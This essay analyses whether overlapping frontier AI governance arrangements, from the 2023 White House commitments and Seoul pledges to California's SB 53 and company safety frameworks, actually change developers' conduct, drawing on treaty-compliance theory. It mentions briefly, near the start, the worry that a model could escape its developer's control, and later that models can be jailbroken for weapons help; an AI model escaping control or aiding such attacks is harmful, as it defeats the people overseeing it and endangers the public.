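# How to judge whether overlapping AI governance arrangements restrain developers

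## What developers have promised since 2023 and what it would mean to restrain them

Frontier AI governance consists of the promises, laws and public bodies through which governments and companies try to manage severe risks from the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main worry is that such a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a damaging cyberattack, or that it could escape its developer's control. Only a few companies, called frontier developers, train these models. The leading ones in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and those in China include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

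No single authority oversees AI developers. Since 2023, they have been subject to a mix of summit pledges, government testing institutes, a European code of practice, American state laws and their own policies, which overlap considerably. Over the same period, developers have published safety policies, opened some models to outside testers and held back some releases. It is hard to tell how much of this they would have done without these arrangements.

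### The arrangements in order of date

The Biden administration announced the first set of promises on July 21, 2023: eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fact sheet, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), opens with a promise to test AI systems for security before release, partly through independent experts. The companies also agreed to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model), to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and to report publicly what their systems can and cannot do.

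In November 2023 the British government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The government told Parliament that it welcomed commitments from the companies present to let a new British institute test their frontier models before deployment. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's summary of the testing session, records that governments and companies acknowledged the need for rigorous assessment of new models before and after deployment, but it contains no promise by any company to hand over a model. This difference matters because judging whether a developer kept a promise requires first establishing what it promised.

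Britain founded the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), while declining to regulate the development of frontier models, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), so AISI has needed developers' consent to access unreleased models. Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, also relies on consent. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers followed in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. By November 2026 CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (PBS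 News, 2026). It had also stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026), so outsiders have less to judge by.

The most far-reaching promise came at the next summit, in Seoul, where sixteen organizations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on May 21, 2024. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. Each agreed to publish a safety framework in time for the following summit, in France. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which capability levels are dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Under the Seoul text, which AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the framework must set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless the developer reduced it, and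 explain how the developer will stay below them. If no safeguard can keep a model's risks below those thresholds, the signatories promise to stop developing it and not to release it.

The text leaves many decisions to the developer. The company sets the thresholds, with input from its home government and other trusted actors "as appropriate", and assesses whether the remaining risk falls below them. It may change its approach if it explains the change publicly, and it may withhold some details from the public if disclosing them would add to the risk or reveal too much commercial information. But the text also states that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a developer that writes its thresholds too vaguely for anyone to check has already fallen short of the commitment.

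METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company policy of this kind appeared that September, eight months before the Seoul summit. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks by December 2025, when twenty had signed the Seoul commitments. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, although the Seoul commitments cover both.

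In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, made similar pledges through a state-backed industry alliance, promising to assess the safety of their models before releasing them. Chinese regulation had required security assessments of many public-facing systems since August 2023. But as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026), the country's rules mostly target harmful content and security flaws and give less attention to catastrophic risk.

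In 2025 safety frameworks started to move from pledge to law. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which dates from that July, a developer of the riskiest models writes a framework before putting a model on the European market and reports serious incidents within days. Signing is optional, but signatories can use the code to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers who don't sign have to show this by other means.

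California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so a company that departs from its own policy can now be breaking the law. Developers must also report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, requires a similar framework and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state's attorney general has already set up a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that takes effect the same day and adds a yearly independent audit of whether companies follow their own frameworks. New York's legislators had also passed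 an audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

At the federal level, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. It directs agencies to work with developers on a voluntary framework that would give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before developers release them to other trusted partners. A model is covered if its ability to carry out cyberattacks passes a threshold that the government sets in a classified process. The order says this part must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August, but it was still secret in mid-October, when Conner published *The Many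 Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Whether the framework is really voluntary is disputed. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which removed them from public access. The Center for American Progress, the think tank where Conner works, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* that the framework is therefore voluntary in name only. On September 29, the administration followed with another executive order and an accord with industry. The vice president presented them as a preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026).

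Many of these arrangements set the same expectation for developers. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, sees an emerging consensus on requiring companies to publish and implement safety frameworks, even as politics has turned against regulation. A single document can therefore go a long way toward satisfying the Seoul commitments, the European code and California's law. If a developer changes its behavior, no single arrangement is the obvious cause, so it makes more sense to ask first what effect the arrangements have had together.

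### Keeping a promise and being changed by it

Compliance is conduct that matches what a rule or promise requires, whatever the reason. Effectiveness is the difference a rule makes to conduct or risk, compared with what would have happened without it. To judge compliance, an observer needs the text of the promise and a record of what the developer did. To judge effectiveness, the observer also needs to estimate what the developer would have done without the arrangements (the no-rules baseline), which no record shows directly.

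An invented example shows the difference between compliance and effect. Suppose a developer promises to give outside testers at least 30 days with every new model before release. Let *b* be the number of days the testers would have had without the promise, and *a* the number they actually get. The developer complies if *a* is 30 or more. The effect of the promise on conduct is *a* − *b*. The promise's depth is the distance from *b* up to 30, or how much it demands beyond what the developer would have done anyway. Whether or not the developer complies, the promise may or may not have changed its conduct, so four cases are possible.

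| | Conduct did not change | Conduct changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer complied** | It would have given testers 30 days anyway, and gives 30. Effect: 0 days. | It would have given them none, and gives 30. Effect: 30 days. |
| **Developer did not comply** | It would have given them none, and gives none. Effect: 0 days. | It would have given them none, and gives 10. Effect: 10 days. |

People tend to overlook the bottom right-hand case. This developer fell 20 days short of its promise, so a scorecard of kept promises would mark it as a failure, but the testers still have ten days they would not otherwise have had. The developer at the top left gets full marks, even though its promise has given the testers no extra time.

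The top right-hand case, in which a developer complies and its conduct changes, also includes changes that make it less cautious. A developer that would have given testers 45 days might see the figure of 30, decide that this is what responsible companies do, and cut testing time by 15 days. A rule restrains a developer only if it makes the developer act more cautiously than it otherwise would, for instance by testing for longer, guarding its model weights better or holding a model back.

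Real events are harder to place in the table because the baseline is usually missing. The 2023 White House commitments included red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. The law firm WilmerHale observed in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) that many AI companies already did this. For those companies, red-teaming by itself belongs at the top left. Their earlier practice does not show whether they would have brought in independent experts for part of it without the commitments.

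OpenAI's release of its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026 is a better candidate for the top right. The company began with a limited preview for selected partners because the US government had asked it to, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote publicly that it had planned an open launch. Developers rarely disclose what they would have done otherwise. But OpenAI may have been responding to the threat of force more than to any framework, since the request came two weeks after the government's action against Anthropic's models and before the voluntary framework was complete.

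Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had yet to give AISI that access by late April 2024. That fact alone does not show whether the three belong at the bottom left or the bottom right. A developer would belong at the bottom right if it was by then negotiating terms of access that it would never have considered without the summit.

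### Documents, conduct and risk

It also matters what a rule is supposed to change. A rule can change documents, as when a company publishes its first safety framework. It can change conduct, such as which tests the company's staff run, how well they protect the model weights, and when they release a model. Or it can change risk, meaning the chance that a model contributes to serious harm and how bad that harm would be.

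Documents are easier to observe than conduct or risk, and much of the patchwork concerns them. But a company can publish a framework that merely describes what it already does. Conduct can also change without much effect on risk. Testers may get their extra ten days and find a serious flaw that the developer then leaves alone, or one developer may hold back a model while a competitor releases an equally capable one. Inferring safety from documents therefore takes two uncertain steps, from documents to conduct and from conduct to risk, and evidence for one step does not support the other. Whether developers have been restrained is first a question about conduct. People ultimately care about risk, but there is little point in crediting the patchwork with lowering it by restraining developers until someone has shown that developers behaved differently because of the patchwork.

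Developers may have signed commitments, published frameworks and admitted testers because governments and rivals pushed them into more caution than they wanted. Or they may have planned to do all of this already, and the summits and laws ratified their plans. The public record would look much the same in either case, so more signatures, frameworks and completed tests do not help to decide between them. The question is which observations, if anyone could make them, would probably differ between the two cases.

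## The view that the rules ratify what developers already planned

Sceptics hold that developers have mostly promised what they were going to do anyway. The argument comes from a dispute in the 1990s about treaties. Scholars of international law had noticed that states generally keep their treaty commitments even though other states rarely punish violations. Abram Chayes, Antonia Handler Chayes, Oran Young and others concluded that punishment matters little. They thought states usually fall short because of unclear wording, limited capacity or changed circumstances, and that consultation and technical help work better than sanctions. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agreed that states generally comply but rejected the conclusion that punishment matters little.

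They illustrate the mistake with a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost 75 percent of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a rival district that has cut nothing. She counts very few mistakes in either district, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra with too little rehearsal time will pick easier music, playing Haydn where it might have tried Mahler, and counting mistakes does not reveal the switch.

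Governments choose their repertoire too. They seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break, so the treaties that exist tend to be ones their members find easy to keep. (Political scientists also dispute how much compliance comes from screening, where a rule attracts only parties who already meant to comply.)

Downs and colleagues measure how demanding a treaty is by its depth, which compares what the treaty requires with what states would have done without it. Ideally, they would measure how much of the benefit of perfect cooperation a treaty captures, but it is hard to say what an ideal treaty would achieve. Even the simpler comparison requires an estimate of what states would have done without the treaty. For this, Downs and colleagues suggest using either states' conduct at the time of signing or the earlier trend carried forward.

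The choice can change the conclusion. SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, required both sides to cut their missile launchers and bombers but allowed their total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent by 1985. Its limits closely matched what both sides were already expected to build. Downs and colleagues take a similar view of the Montreal Protocol on gases that destroy the ozone layer, citing research that concluded the treaty codified reductions polluters were prepared to make voluntarily. Most of the emissions cuts came before ratification.

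### How much punishment a deep promise needs

Deeper promises are also more tempting to break. Downs and colleagues show this with a model of two countries that each charge a 100 percent tariff and agree to cut it by the same amount. Both gain if both comply, but each can gain more for a while by raising its own tariff while the other complies. The deal holds because each country threatens to go back to high tariffs for some number of periods if the other cheats.

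Let *G* be what a country gains per period when both comply, compared with having no treaty. Let *T* be the extra gain from cheating for one period, and *δ* the weight the country gives to the next period relative to this one. A punishment lasting *n* periods deters cheating if

*T* ≤ *G*(*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ⁿ).

The paper sets *δ* at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5 percent. A country that cheats then loses about 1.85 times *G* over two periods of punishment, and 19 times *G* if the punishment never ends. But *T* grows faster than *G* as the treaty gets deeper. In the quadratic version of the model in the paper's appendix, doubling the tariff cut quadruples *T* but not *G*. With the paper's numbers, sustaining a 5 percent cut takes two periods of punishment. No punishment can sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent, because beyond that a country gains more by cheating than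 it loses, even if the other country never cooperates again.

These percentages depend on invented preferences, so they are not evidence about AI, but the general pattern may carry over. If weak penalties can only hold parties to shallow promises, good compliance under weak penalties suggests that the promises were shallow. The problem could be worse for companies in a race, because a developer that expects the next two years to decide the winner will give little weight to later punishment. If *δ* falls to 0.8, a cheat loses only four times *G*, even if the punishment never ends.

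This reasoning assumes that a party gains by breaking the promise while others keep it. But nobody gains much by departing from some agreements, such as a common procedure for reporting accidents, so these can change conduct without punishment. Downs and colleagues admit that their argument "fizzles" if conflicts of interest matter much less in regulation than game theorists assume.

In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs (1998) later looked for the pattern in fifty multilateral environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only nonbinding arbitration, while ten referred to a specific sanction or sanctioning procedure, fines, or domestic enforcement. Downs and two colleagues scored each agreement for depth and for enforcement, and the two scores correlated at 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match.

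This supports the sceptics less than it might seem to. Depth here meant how much conduct changed from the time of signing, whereas in the 1996 paper it meant what a treaty demanded. Any later improvement therefore counts as depth, including improvement that cheaper technology would have brought anyway. If sanctions work, agreements with sanctions will also show more change, so the correlation may exist partly because the rules altered conduct. Downs calls the depth measure "admittedly crude".

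The 1996 paper also describes a rule that worked. From 1954 to 1978, oil tankers discharged between three and thirty times as much oil as international limits allowed. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks and let port authorities detain ships without the right certificate. Detention cost an operator some $20,000 a day. Owners installed the tanks, despite the expense, and compliance became almost perfect. So the paper's argument is compatible with rules that change what companies do, provided that breaking them is expensive.

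Breaking AI rules is often cheap. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year when Gallagher wrote, so the company would have taken in $1 million in under half an hour. Prović (2025) argues in *From Code to Compliance* that the success of the EU's code of practice will depend on political will and the capacity to enforce it.

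Downs, however, counts as punishment anything that offsets the gain from a violation, including a damaged reputation or exclusion from other agreements as well as fines. A developer that loses the trust of governments and customers could lose far more than $1 million. Downs also points out that punishment will be rare if the threat of it works, so a year without fines under SB 53 would not show that the law has no effect.

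### Company frameworks came before the Seoul pledge

The order of events seems to favor the sceptics. Anthropic published the first company framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed with its Preparedness Framework on December 18. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's on May 17, 2024. Four days later, sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish such frameworks. That September, Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) reported that three industry leaders had relatively detailed frameworks and that the sixteen signatories intended to establish their own "in a similar spirit". Those three leaders were among the sixteen, and had already done, at least in outline, the main thing they promised.

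The Seoul text also resembles the frameworks in its design. Anthropic's policy committed it to stricter safeguards if a model passed a given capability level, and the Seoul thresholds work in much the same way. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* reported the news as "AI companies agree to RSPs in Seoul", RSP being short for responsible scaling policy. The signatories also affirm that they will implement "current best practices", which are presumably practices that somebody already follows. The copy held by AGORA lists eight, several of which repeat White House commitments from ten months earlier.

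OpenAI's own account of its progress also supports this view. Its *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) covers its promises from Bletchley and Seoul. The section on frontier risk opens with the Preparedness Framework, which predates the Seoul pledge by five months.

Legislators then built on what companies had written. Anthropic (2026) says the principles behind voluntary policies like its own helped inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code. Anthropic has an interest in claiming credit, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, also describes company frameworks as a foundation for regulation. Gallagher thinks the laws add legal weight to the frameworks but leave companies to decide what the frameworks contain and to do the checking.

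Lawmakers have a practical reason to ratify existing practice. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of responsible scaling policies and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's. Part of the aim from the start was to test practices that regulation could later adopt. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that, in the present political environment, it is much easier for regulation to require what developers already do than what none of them does.

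SB 53 also lets each developer write the framework it must obey. Anthropic published a separate document for this purpose rather than using its more detailed scaling policy. According to Gallagher, the document defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. If so, Anthropic could comply with the law while departing from the more demanding policy it had published voluntarily.

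All three leaders published their frameworks before the Seoul summit but after the White House commitments of July 2023. In an October 26 progress report on those commitments, written for the Bletchley summit, OpenAI (2023) said it was developing its Preparedness Framework. Publishing before a summit also doesn't prove that a company acted independently, since it may know the summit is coming and publish in time for it. A commentator in the forum post *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* hoped that DeepMind had been "rushing to get something out" before Seoul and would follow it with something stronger, though this was only a guess about DeepMind's motives. The same problem affects the Montreal example, because polluters who see a treaty coming may cut their emissions before anyone ratifies it.

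Rivals may have influenced developers more than governments did. Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones "within a few months". OpenAI took about three months and DeepMind about eight. These dates fit influence from rivals about as well as they fit pressure from the summits. Private statements from the time about why each company wrote its framework would be better evidence.

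The Seoul commitments required much more change from some signatories than from others. A promise that changes little for Anthropic can change a lot for a company that has no framework and no plans for one. Wildeford reports in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 all issued frameworks around the Paris summit in February 2025, the deadline that the companies had accepted in Seoul. The deadline probably had something to do with this, but it may have affected only when these companies published, and a new document does not necessarily mean new conduct. According to Gallagher, xAI's first version consisted largely of placeholders, and a more complete one arrived six months late.

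### Whether a promise survives once it becomes costly

In July 2024, two months after Seoul, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted more bluntly that company frameworks "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". As Gallagher recounts their reasoning, training a frontier model costs so much that developers depend on investors and on the companies that supply computing power, and these backers will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce returns. Even a company that starts out caring about safety must then act like a profit maximizer or lose the means to stay at the frontier. Gallagher thinks events have proved them right, above all Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

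Karnofsky, who pushed for that change, agrees with much of this. He doesn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. If a company made the commitment just to look good, he expects it to abandon the commitment once keeping it would clearly constrain the company.

But Karnofsky also describes a change that he thinks would not have happened without something very much like the policy. Anthropic's models became considerably harder to jailbreak, or trick past their safeguards, for help with chemical and biological weapons. This improvement came from filters that researchers prioritized largely because the policy put pressure on them to do so. Running the filters then took cooperation from many departments with other priorities, all of which knew from the policy that this was the company's goal. Karnofsky worked on the policy, so he is not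 a neutral witness, and we can't observe what Anthropic would have done without it. He is fairly frank about its failings, however, and isn't sure that the jailbreak work deserved all the effort it got.

Karnofsky's account fits the tariff model fairly well. He thinks much of the policy's force came from making a goal public and giving it the leadership's support, so that anyone who endangered it met resistance. He also thinks embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews can still be a strong incentive. Such penalties may be enough to make busy teams build filters, but they are unlikely to make a company stop training models while its competitors continue.

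If a company's own policy counts as part of the patchwork, then the patchwork changed conduct at Anthropic. A sceptic can answer that Anthropic was only writing down what it already planned to do, and that the summit and the state law added nothing to the policy. Both sides could accept every fact in Karnofsky's account, so they need to agree on what the no-rules baseline includes before they argue about the evidence.

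Even a promise that requires nothing new can restrain a developer later. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which promises outside testers 30 days with each new model, already gives them 30 days when it signs. At signing, the promise therefore has no depth. Two years later, competition is fiercer, and without the promise the developer would give testers only 10 days. If it still gives them 30, the promise has added 20 days. An observer who used conduct at signing as the baseline would see no effect.

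Karnofsky has seen a mild version of this inside Anthropic. In May 2025 the company published a report on why its safeguards met the policy's standard. Since then, when people have discussed loosening those safeguards, someone has often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in the next update. Having to explain changes discourages backsliding but doesn't forbid it. That may not be enough, and GovAI worries that other developers will treat Anthropic's revised policy as an excuse to weaken their own.

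Written standards with legal backing may last longer. The EU code turns the AI Act's general requirements into concrete standards, and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that the code will probably move frontier companies toward safer practices. The article came out just after the code, so this was a forecast.

### Other reasons for developers to be careful

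Sceptics can also accept that developers have become more cautious in some ways without crediting the patchwork. Downs and colleagues say that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for international cooperation than all efforts at dispute resolution and enforcement combined. AI developers likewise have reasons for caution that don't depend on the rules. A model that obeys an attacker's instructions is a bad product, so a company will want to fix it whether or not it has signed anything. After a serious incident, a board may decide to spend more on security. A developer may also react to what its models can do. Karnofsky explains that Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Another company with the same test results might have done the same without a policy,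 although it might also have had no rule for how to respond to them.

Self-interest is a rival explanation only if it would have produced the same conduct without the rule. Rules often work by changing what is in a company's interest. A developer that writes a framework because it wants to sell models in Europe is responding to both self-interest and European law, so evidence of a commercial motive does not prove that it would have written the framework without the law.

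Government compulsion is harder for defenders of the patchwork to account for. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and the withdrawal of two Anthropic models under export controls are among the clearer cases of developers departing from their own plans. Sceptics attribute both to power that the US government already had. Defenders might reply that Downs counts threats made outside an agreement as part of its enforcement. But that supports the pledges only if the government was punishing conduct that they ruled out. If the Commerce Department would have done the same without the Seoul meeting, the pledges did not contribute to the restraint, unless the testing that developers had agreed to provided the department's evidence.

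## The view that soft and overlapping rules change what developers do

Defenders of the patchwork can make their case without relying on threats by starting from the theory that Downs and colleagues attacked, often called the managerial account of compliance. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states tend to keep the treaties they sign. They concede that nobody can prove either this or the rival claim that states break treaties whenever it benefits them. But they think their assumption is more useful to anyone who wants to improve compliance, and they give reasons to find it plausible. Officials have too little time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every rule, so they mostly follow the rules they have. Years of negotiation can change what a government thinks its interests are. Within a bureaucracy, anyone who argues for openly breaking a treaty "bears a heavy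 burden of persuasion".

On this view, most breaches are not calculated. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of ozone-destroying chemicals, as the treaty required. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without technical help, so punishing them would have achieved little. Chayes and Chayes recommend technical help where countries lack capacity, dispute resolution where the wording is unclear, and transparency to bring policy into line over time. In practice these merge into "jawboning", in which the other parties keep asking a suspected offender to explain itself until it runs out of excuses and must either conform or openly defy the rule.

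Their main example is a radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometers from the nearest border, although a 1972 treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviets claimed for years that it tracked objects in space. Eventually they admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar, and the United States never seriously considered leaving the treaty. But the United States had also tied progress on future arms agreements to the radar. Japan accepted a temporary halt to whaling when the United States threatened trade sanctions. Downs would count both forms of pressure as enforcement, so these cases don't show that persuasion works by itself.

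Chayes and Chayes also acknowledge that even perfect compliance can be useless. The whale population crashed while members of the whaling convention kept to their quotas, because the quotas were too high.

AI developers run into the same difficulties as governments. Anthropic found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It also cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need government help. Unclear wording can hinder honest developers, but it can also protect those that do little to keep their promises. The White House commitments of 2023 included rewards for outsiders who report flaws. A year later, Google, Microsoft and Meta had reward programs that excluded jailbreaks, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. The researcher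 Zach Stein-Perlman told the publication that even a program with many exclusions arguably complied. The managerial solution would be for somebody to settle what the promise means, but as Gallagher points out, no independent body can do this for a company's safety framework before a model is released.

### How a pledge could reach the people who build models

A theory about governments doesn't explain how a summit pledge would affect an engineer or a product manager. Defenders have suggested several ways it could. If one of these made a difference, it should have left its own dated record that would be hard to explain otherwise.

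Public deadlines are the simplest mechanism. If they matter, companies that accepted a deadline should tend to finish the work shortly before it, while other companies should show no such pattern. Internal plans should show managers assigning people to the job, or bringing it forward, because of the date. Several developers did publish frameworks around the February 2025 deadline, though sceptics doubt that it changed more than the timing. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, Raustiala and Victor's study of the international rules on seeds and plant genes, gives that doubt some support. Under a credible public deadline, negotiators usually reached agreement even when they disagreed, but they did so by writing broad language that hid their differences. Better evidence of a deadline's effect would therefore be a demanding promise that appears in the final document but was missing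 from drafts written before the company accepted the deadline.

Companies can also set public targets for themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress on them. By April 2 it had reported meeting two, having launched ambitious research projects and completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. This evidence is specific and dated, but a company can choose goals it already expects to reach, and an internal report requires it to give up little.

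Outside tests could change what a developer does by revealing flaws it didn't know about. The evidence would be a repair that the developer had not scheduled, made after a tester reported a flaw. Developers have made repairs after government tests, but their own staff might have found and fixed the same flaws soon afterward. The strongest evidence would be repairs of flaws that the company's own testers had missed, or had found and decided not to fix.

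Tests could also influence developers through their reputations. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons, 1998) reviews the argument that agreements make breaches more visible and therefore more damaging to a state's reputation. AI tests can have a similar effect only if outsiders see the results. Grant Fergusson of the advocacy group EPIC complained to the publication Transformer in 2024 that even when companies claimed comprehensive red-teaming, nobody outside the companies knew what they had tested for or found.

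Anthropic also hoped that if a model reached a dangerous capability level, the company could use the test results to persuade other developers and governments to act. It now says that this mostly failed. Publishing test results can't settle a dispute about risk when the results are ambiguous. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

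A rule may also strengthen the people inside a company who already want more caution. Simmons describes a similar effect in governments, where leaders sometimes welcome an international obligation because it helps them against opponents at home. They also find it easier to make a concession when an outside authority requires it. Karnofsky had this kind of pressure in mind when he worked on company safety policies, and *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* gives their first goal as creating "forcing functions" that make developers work urgently on reducing risk. If a rule has this effect, budget requests, messages and minutes of launch meetings should show safety staff losing an argument, citing the rule, and then winning. If people cite the rule only after the decision, it probably didn't influence the outcome.

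The same pressure can distort judgment. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky as saying that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. A policy also gives staff little help if their leaders are free to rewrite it. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that a pause always really depended on whether Anthropic's leadership thought it was a good idea.

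A state law is harder for a developer's leaders to set aside, but somebody still has to notice violations. Hamid Ekbia, who directs an AI policy institute at Syracuse University, thinks California's SB 53 relies too much on whistleblowers for this, according to *California's AI Transparency Law 'Best We Could Hope For' in Current Climate* (Munoz, 2025).

Rivals may also copy one another. Anthropic says that some companies have added filters against bioweapons requests similar to its own. These companies could have been responding to the same danger rather than imitating Anthropic, since companies whose models reach the same abilities at about the same time will need similar defenses. The evidence for imitation would be stronger if they had copied arbitrary details, such as an unusual threshold or definition, or if their internal documents cited Anthropic's policy as the reason for acting.

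Copying can also make companies less careful. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the 2026 revision as no longer committing Anthropic to withhold potentially unsafe models if another developer has already released such models.

### How company frameworks became law

Finally, a voluntary promise may change little at first but give lawmakers something to make binding. Chayes and Chayes describe treaties that developed this way. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer contained no substantive obligations. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required governments to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 the governments agreed to phase out these chemicals completely by the same date.

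Dissatisfaction with AI labs' voluntary promises was part of the reason California legislated. State senator Scott Wiener told Lawfare that people in the industry had invited him to dinners and salons, where they worried about relying on "non-binding pledges from AI labs". He introduced SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. Wiener's office summarized the approach they recommended as "trust, but verify". A new bill, SB 53, drew on that report. An analysis for the California State Assembly called it much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, it gave the United States its first enforceable framework for the most advanced AI systems.

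SB 53 adopted the form of the companies' own policies, so California's attorney general can now enforce a framework that the developer wrote itself. New York's RAISE Act creates similar duties. Both laws cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, but New York's cap rises to $3 million for later violations.

In Europe, the penalties come from the AI Act, not the code of practice. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the fine could be as much as $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

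None of this strengthens a weak framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects, as Gallagher does, that companies set and check their own standards. It adds that SB 53 does not require a company that discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a deployed system to reduce that risk. A company's own framework might require this, and SB 53 would then make the promise enforceable. But a developer has a reason to promise less if it knows its promises will become legal duties, and Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document for SB 53.

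If the promises in developers' voluntary frameworks influenced the law, we would expect legislators to have borrowed the frameworks' structure and said so. If the law then influenced developers, we would expect those with weak frameworks to have changed their practices as it took effect, and those that wanted to loosen a safeguard to have decided against it because of legal advice. Evidence about how legislators drafted the law can't establish that it influenced developers.

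Companies were still quietly pushing back against SB 53 in 2025, although it was much weaker than SB 1047, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported. Chayes and Chayes reason that governments would not negotiate treaties so carefully unless they expected to be bound by them. By the same logic, the companies' resistance suggests that they expected SB 53 to affect them. But they may have objected to the paperwork, or to the precedent for stricter laws, without expecting SB 53 itself to make them more cautious.

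In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains why the company backed SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, even though these laws required so little. He says that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have created pointless work while missing the real dangers. Disclosure would let the public and scientists see risks as they emerged, and lawmakers could later use that evidence to write more precise rules. Another reason was that few policymakers or companies were willing to go further.

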